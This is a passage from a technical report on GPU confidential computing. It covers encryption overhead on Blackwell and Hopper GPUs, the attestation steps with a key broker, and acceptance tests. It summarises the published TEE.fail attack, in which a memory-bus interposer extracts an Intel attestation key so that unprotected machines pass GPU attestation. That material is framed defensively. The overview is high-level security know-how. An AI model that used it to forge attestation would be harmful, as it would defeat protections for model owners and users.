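| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13% more time per step |
| The same | 8 B200s | The same model, 8-bit | 24% more time per step |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 21% less throughput |
| The same | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% less throughput |
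| The same | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 18% less throughput |
| The same | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% less throughput |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Each step needs less arithmetic but nearly as many launches and exchanges, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the step. The 8-bit result has the same cause, since 8-bit arithmetic shortens computation but not communication.

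Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured far higher overheads in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. With eight GPUs, the GPT-2-XL step took 81.8 times as long.

One study examined data-parallel training, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes different examples and then averages its gradients with the others. The GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradients around it, an exchange called an all-reduce. With n GPUs, an all-reduce takes 2(n − 1) rounds. Each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives in every round, so it performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce. Training GPT-2-XL took 142 all-reduces per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 3 × 142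 = 1,704 operations per step.

The count of operations is sound, but the overhead of each one was not measured with NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this setup, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' compute engines. Their results came within 16% of a real H100 in confidential mode, but they made that comparison only for training on one GPU, which doesn't use the link between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts that link in hardware, which reduces the link's bandwidth by 10–20%. GPT-2-XL also ran with only one example per GPU, so each GPU did very little computation for each full exchange of gradients. The GPT-2-XL figures are therefore a reason to be wary of encrypting gradients in software, but they don't predict how a B200 would perform.

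Sending gradients in larger batches may still work in other setups. PyTorch lets the user set the batch size. Raising it to 400 MB cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to 3.03 times.

The cause of the training slowdown on Blackwell is less clear. The Blackwell study attributes all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 microseconds per small exchange on H200s, whose links carry plaintext, and 10 to 15 on B300s, whose links are encrypted, so most of that delay must come from something other than encryption. Verma and Drean suspect set-up work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. For large transfers, the B300s lost 11% of bandwidth and the H200s 6%, so encryption may account for part of the loss there.

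### Protected PCIe and encrypted NVLink

Hopper and Blackwell protect groups of GPUs in different ways. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Hopper's method, Protected PCIe, which works only on servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which route traffic between the GPUs. One CVM receives all eight GPUs. The mode still encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPUs, but not data on NVLink. NVIDIA made it generally available with CUDA 12.8.

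Blackwell encrypts NVLink and lets a CVM have any number of GPUs up to eight.

| | Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Encrypted NVLink (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per CVM | Exactly eight | Up to eight |
| NVSwitch chips | Trusted with plaintext | See only ciphertext |
| What an attacker probing NVLink could read | Activations, gradients and any weights in transit | Probably the size and timing of messages |
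| Path to the CPU | Bounce buffers | Bounce buffers, with TDISP as a planned alternative |

Protected PCIe can keep out a hostile hypervisor because no other virtual machine has a GPU on the same links. It does not protect against someone with probes in the server room, so Lee and colleagues rejected it for their threat model. They also object that a customer who needs two GPUs has to take eight.

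On an unprotected server, the NVSwitch can add up the GPUs' results and send each GPU the total, a feature that depends on multicast. Blackwell's encryption not only reduces bandwidth but also prevents this, because the switch cannot read the encrypted numbers. The GPUs have to do the additions and send more data. Verma and Drean present this limitation as a difference between Blackwell and Hopper, but NVIDIA's operations guide lists multicast as unsupported under Protected PCIe as well.

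### Encrypting before the GPU asks

Encryption causes most of the slowdown when a server swaps data between CPU and GPU memory, and PipeLLM targets this overhead directly. OPT-66B, a language model with 132 GB of weights, does not fit in an H100's 80 GB, so the server keeps some layers in CPU memory and sends them to the GPU as needed. Tan and colleagues found that confidential mode cut the model's throughput by up to 88.2%, mostly because the GPU waited while the CPU encrypted the next layer.

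PipeLLM predicts which data the program will copy next and encrypts it ahead of time. It bases the prediction on patterns in the program's earlier copy requests. These patterns are easy to find because models use their layers in a fixed order, and servers usually restore paused conversations either oldest first or newest first.

PipeLLM also has to guess the value that the shared message counter will have when the program asks for the data. Suppose the counter stands at 1, and PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C for values 1, 2 and 3. The program asks for C and then A, and does not want B:

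1. PipeLLM holds C back, because its value is still two steps away.
2. It sends A, which moves the counter to 2.
3. It sends a one-byte dummy message in place of B, which moves the counter to 3.
4. It sends C.

If the counter has already passed the predicted value, PipeLLM must discard the ciphertext and encrypt the block again. It also write-protects the original data, so any change by the program causes a page fault and cancels the prepared copy. Unused ciphertext stays in the CVM's private memory, so the host never sees two different blocks encrypted with the same counter value.

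With PipeLLM, the loss stayed below 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters, and the applications needed no changes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that PipeLLM adds new side channels. For example, the dummy messages might reveal to the host when a guess was wrong.

A GPU with more memory makes some of this unnecessary. OPT-66B would fit in a B200's 183 GB with room for its cache, and the Blackwell study advises keeping both weights and cache on the GPU as long as they fit.

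### Features lost in confidential mode

Some costs do not appear in a benchmark because the feature is simply missing. NVIDIA's operations guide and the Blackwell study list these among others:

| Missing or limited | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into hardware partitions | A small job occupies a whole GPU |
| Multi-Process Service, which helps several programs share a GPU | Small programs share the GPU less efficiently |
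| Registration of existing host memory for direct GPU access | Some programs need rewriting |
| Accurate timing of GPU events | Software that tests several versions of a program may choose a slow one |
| Profiling of GPU programs | Developers have to measure from the CPU side or use the unprotected developer mode |
| GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory | Traffic between servers has to pass through the CPU |

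Operators also have to keep NVIDIA's driver loaded. If the driver exits, it destroys the session keys, and the GPU won't start a new session until a reset has erased its memory. The server must then load the model weights again.

The loss of GPUDirect RDMA matters most for large training runs, which need far more than eight GPUs. Gradients sent to another server must go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, with software encryption at both ends. Some inference services have the same problem because they process prompts on one server and send the key-value cache to another, which generates the answers. The Blackwell study did not measure either case, so its figures of 1–3% for serving and 10–13% for training apply only within a single server.

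## Checking that the protection is on

If a host switches off a GPU's protection, the customer's program still runs and gives the same answers, often a little faster. Customers can't tell from normal operation whether protection is on, so they need proof from the hardware before they send the GPU anything secret.

In NVIDIA's reference architecture for running a model on someone else's server, this check comes down to deciding whether to release the model's decryption key. The model arrives encrypted, and a service called a key broker holds the key. NVIDIA says the broker sends the key into protected memory only after the hardware has passed attestation. Releasing the key by mistake can expose the owner's weights, whereas earlier mistakes only cause delays.

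### From the first request to the key

Suppose a company wants to run its model in a CVM with one H100. The GPU steps below follow the analysis by Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the functions of NVIDIA's verifier, the program that checks a GPU's evidence:

1. The CVM creates a key pair and obtains a signed report from its CPU. The report covers the public key, a random nonce from the broker and measurements, which are hashes of the software that the CVM started with. The broker checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the image that the company built. It also checks that debug mode is off, because in that mode an Intel host can read the CVM's private memory.
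2. The verifier, running in the CVM, checks the GPU's certificates and whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
3. It sends the GPU a new nonce and receives a signed report that includes it. An old report that the host had saved would contain the wrong nonce.
4. It compares the firmware measurements in the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. It confirms that the GPU is in full confidential mode.
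6. The broker confirms that the report came from the GPU with which this CVM has its encrypted session.
7. The broker encrypts the model key with the CVM's public key from step 1 and sends it.

The broker can rely on the verifier's results because step 1 established which verifier the CVM is running.

The public key in step 1 prevents a substitution that separate checks of network identity and attestation would miss. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an attacker who reads a client's request and relays it to the genuine service. The client sees a valid network identity, valid attestation and the right answer, but the identity and the attestation belong to different machines. If the broker encrypts the model key for the public key in the CPU's report, a machine in the middle receives only ciphertext.

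### Secure boot and the H100's keys

A GPU report can be trusted only as far as the firmware that produced it, so the H100 verifies its firmware in stages, each checking the next. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU. The FSP's boot ROM, whose code cannot be changed after manufacture, checks the same firmware again. The FSP then verifies the loader for the GSP, and the loader verifies the GSP's main firmware. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA engineer as saying that the GSP then starts SEC2, but they could not observe this step because it happens inside the chip.

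Each GPU also has a Device Identity Key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of some of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs its reports. If the measured firmware changes, so does the attestation key. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
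| Root | Its own stored copy | The starting point for trust in NVIDIA's signatures |
| Model | The driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | The driver | Links NVIDIA to the individual GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies this GPU as genuine |
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could supply a false root and a complete set of false certificates beneath it.

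The verifier then queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any certificate, as it might if a GPU's key leaked. These queries pass through the host, which can block them, so a broker must treat a missing answer as a failure. A nonce in each query stops the host from replaying an answer that predates the revocation.

NVIDIA's accounts differ on which processor handles attestation. A 2023 talk names the FSP, while the company's patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

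### Firmware, mode and driver

An H100 report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the firmware versions, so the verifier can download the matching reference files from NVIDIA. These files have their own certificates, which the verifier checks before using the reference values in them. If any measurement doesn't match its reference value, the GPU fails verification.

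Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that record 9 may fail to match because of a known fault, so a mismatch does not always mean an attack. Fully stopping and restarting the virtual machine helps, but rebooting from inside it does not. The broker can't distinguish the fault from tampering, so it should withhold the key until a new report passes.

The "driver" reference file has a misleading name. According to a participant in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, GPU attestation covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver itself. The driver negotiates all the session keys, so an altered driver could leak them to the host without causing a mismatch in the GPU's report.

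The CPU's measurements therefore have to cover the driver. Google recommends Secure Boot, which makes the CVM load only drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. Measuring the exact image is stricter because it also rules out old signed drivers.

The GPU's mode needs a separate check, because a genuine GPU with the right firmware can still be in the unprotected developer mode. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a deployment checklist, gives the command `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q` for this. The command's output comes through the driver in the CVM, so it means little until the CVM has passed its own check.

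After these checks, the customer can mark the GPU as ready. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the driver uses this setting to track whether the system has passed attestation. If someone clears it afterwards, the driver fails to load until the whole virtual machine resets.

### Tying the GPU to the CVM

Every check except step 6 could succeed even if the CVM and the GPU were in different buildings. The H100's report describes the GPU and includes a nonce, but it does not identify the CVM that will use the GPU.

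On the H100, software in the CVM provides that link. The driver opens an encrypted session with the attached GPU and requests its report. If the CPU's report shows that the driver and verifier are genuine, the broker can trust that they used the GPU in that session. With TDISP, trusted firmware on the CPU opens the device session, so the link would depend less on software in the CVM.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report in the user-data field of the CPU's report. That field holds 64 bytes, enough for a hash of the GPU report but not the report itself. Nesting prevents anyone from swapping the GPU report later, but it does not prove that the GPU is attached to the same machine, because a program could nest a report it received over the network. The broker still has to trust the code that did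 the nesting, relying on the CPU's signature to do so.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker with physical access could forge that signature. They built an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory module and its socket, and used it to observe the traffic to DDR5 memory. The equipment was mostly second-hand and cost less than $1,000. They also controlled the server's operating system, as a hostile host would.

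The attack exploited how server CPUs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to recover an Intel key that certifies a machine's attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status.

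With that key, they could sign a report for a CVM that did not exist. They then attacked dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running applications in Intel CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs. They ran a programming notebook service and a language model's front end without any TEE protection, yet both passed NVIDIA's attestation:

| Evidence | What the checker found | What was true |
|---|---|---|
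| CPU report | A valid signature and the expected measurements | The researchers had forged it |
| GPU report | A valid NVIDIA signature | It came from a genuine GPU in another computer |
| Location of the work | Apparently a protected CVM and GPU | A machine with no protection |

NVIDIA's report was genuine, and the researchers did not break the GPU or extract its keys. But nothing in the report tied the GPU to the machine that presented it. A new nonce did not help, because an attacker can forward it to a GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's answer. The software that should have provided that link was missing, and the forged CPU report hid this.

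If the GPU's report had been tied to one CVM, the attackers would have had to connect a protected GPU to their fake CVM. They could still have read every prompt and weight on the CPU side before encrypting it for the GPU, and no GPU report can prevent that once the CPU's report is forged.

The stolen key can also sign false reports for any computer, not just the one it came from. A cloud administrator who never opens a server could use a key that someone extracted elsewhere, so TEE.fail matters even to customers whose provider guards its buildings well.

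### Physical attacks and the vendors' response

Intel confirms in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but states that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no plans for a fix. The researchers had extracted signing keys from inside a CVM on AMD's newest generation of processors, even though these processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

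Intel told the researchers that a microcode update could not change the encryption engine. The companies' position is consistent with their published guarantees, but it leaves a gap for customers who chose confidential computing to avoid having to trust the server's owner.

One response has been to verify the CPU and GPU together. Intel's attestation service now checks a CVM and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one process, and staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for such results. The draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), defines a field that records whether all the components are provably bound to one another, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". Customers should release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. Another field identifies the purpose of the GPU's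 report, such as bounce-buffer mode or TDISP, so that nobody can reuse the report for a different purpose.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) standardizes how a verifier reports a binding, but the verifier still has to establish that binding. The binding field is optional, so a broker should reject results that omit it. The profile is still a draft, and its July revision expires on 20 January 2027.

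The draft's sample result shows why a broker should read beyond the overall verdict. The sample approves the system as a whole, yet it lists the Intel platform as out of date, with two security advisories. It also reports that the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware have no reference values. These are only sample values, but they show that the format allows an approval with such warnings. The sample is also valid for eight hours, even though the evidence describes a single moment.

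The other response has been to check where the server is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular CPUs that the customer knows to be in secure locations. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a CVM's report to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with its own keys, to show that both came from the same physical machine. This would stop an attacker from combining a genuine data centre's evidence with a CVM elsewhere.

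Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, a standard way for operators to sign for their hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, explains that the operator signs an identifier for each machine. A factory reset creates a new identifier, which cancels the old endorsement. Intel had not yet released the tools when the post appeared. The post also reports that Azure already signs a statement that a CVM is running in its cloud, while Google Cloud had no equivalent for ordinary CVMs.

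These measures would stop a key from an unknown machine outside an approved data centre. They offer less protection against a key extracted inside one, and they require the customer to trust the operator's guards and staff. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about rogue administrators, but it gives up much of the original aim for one who considers the cloud company itself hostile.

### What a valid report leaves open

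If the signing keys are safe, attestation can establish a device's identity, firmware and security settings, but not that the firmware is free of bugs. A matching hash means that the GPU runs the version NVIDIA published, including any flaws in it. Because the firmware is closed, outsiders cannot look for those flaws in its source code. Attestation also does not reveal the function of the 1,042 registers that still returned values in the H100 scan.

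People also read too much into reports. The H100 does not encrypt its device memory, so its report cannot confirm that hardware memory encryption is active, but *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes NVIDIA's report as confirming this.

### An acceptance test

Customers can test some of this behaviour on a machine of their own, then use attestation to check that a rented GPU has the same firmware and settings. The tests below use invented data and extend the earlier filter tests to all four conditions. For each one, a program in the CVM fills GPU memory with a recognizable pattern:

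| Condition | Harmless test | Expected result | What the result cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can map the page into another context | While one program holds the pattern, a second program in the same CVM reads all the memory it can allocate | The second program never finds the pattern | That a compromised driver could not create a bad mapping |
| Nobody can unmap the page without authorization | The program uses more unified memory than the GPU has, so pages move out and back, and then checks every page. The host searches shared memory for the pattern | Every page returns intact, and the host finds only ciphertext | That the user approved each move, since NVIDIA's design leaves this to the driver |
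| The host cannot reach the page over MMIO | The host searches for the pattern through the BARs, first with protection off and then with it on | The pattern appears only with protection off | That writes, debug ports and the management controller are also closed |
| The device clears the page before reuse | The program frees the memory and another program reads it before writing. The tester then resets the GPU, assigns it to a second CVM and repeats the read | The pattern never appears | That the device clears caches, registers and pages outside the sample |

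The third row is a control run with protection off. If the host cannot find the pattern even then, the search is faulty, and failing to find the pattern with protection on is not evidence that the protection works.

The first two tests check normal operation more than resistance to attack. A driver that behaves properly during a test could still have a flaw that only an unusual request triggers. On hardware built like Graviton, the tester could also check that the device rejects an unmapping command sent without the user's authorization code. NVIDIA's design has no such command.

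Calling a function that should fail in confidential mode is a quick way to check for configuration mistakes. NVIDIA's operations guide lists functions that should return a "not supported" error in this mode, such as `cudaHostRegister`, which gives the GPU direct access to existing host memory. If that call succeeds, protection is probably off. Getting the error is only weak evidence that protection is on, because altered software could return the same error.

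The key broker needs testing too. NVIDIA's configuration checklist gives four acceptance results: the CVM boots, attestation succeeds, the broker releases a test key, and the model answers requests. A broker that gave its key to anyone would pass all four. The tester should therefore add cases that ought to fail, again with a worthless test key:

- Change one file in the CVM's image.
- Submit a GPU report with an old nonce.
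- Put the GPU in developer mode.
- Combine the CVM's report with one from a GPU in another server.
- Block the connection to NVIDIA's revocation service.

The broker should refuse to release the key each time. These tests do not cover TEE.fail, because a forged CPU report would pass even a working broker's checks.

### When to check again

Attestation describes a system at one moment, and the host can change that system later. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that a CVM's hardware stays the same throughout its life and requires operators to block changes such as adding a GPU while it runs. If the hardware does change, the earlier attestation result no longer applies.

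| Event | What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPU reset or driver restart | The session keys, and the GPU's memory is empty | GPU attestation, before reloading the weights |
| CVM restart | The CVM's temporary keys and possibly its software | The whole procedure |
| Firmware update | Measurements, and usually the attestation key | The whole procedure with new reference values, and the acceptance tests on the customer's own machine |
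| Reassignment to another CVM | The link between the GPU and its user | The whole procedure in the new CVM |
| A security notice or revoked certificate | Which versions the broker should accept | An update to the broker's rules, then the whole procedure |

Firmware updates can affect test results as well as attestation. Gu and colleagues ran their register scan on an H100 with firmware older than the minimum NVIDIA set in August 2025. Newer firmware may expose different registers, so the scan would have to be rerun before anyone applied its result to a current server.

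NVIDIA states that attestation on servers that use Protected PCIe covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so the customer has to check more devices. On a server with eight GPUs and four switches, one outdated or misconfigured device should be enough for the broker to withhold the key.

If a later report fails, the broker can refuse to release new keys, but it cannot recall a key it has already released, which may already have been used to decrypt the weights. Using a separate key for each session would limit the damage for prompts and other new data, but would not help with weights that an attacker has already copied.
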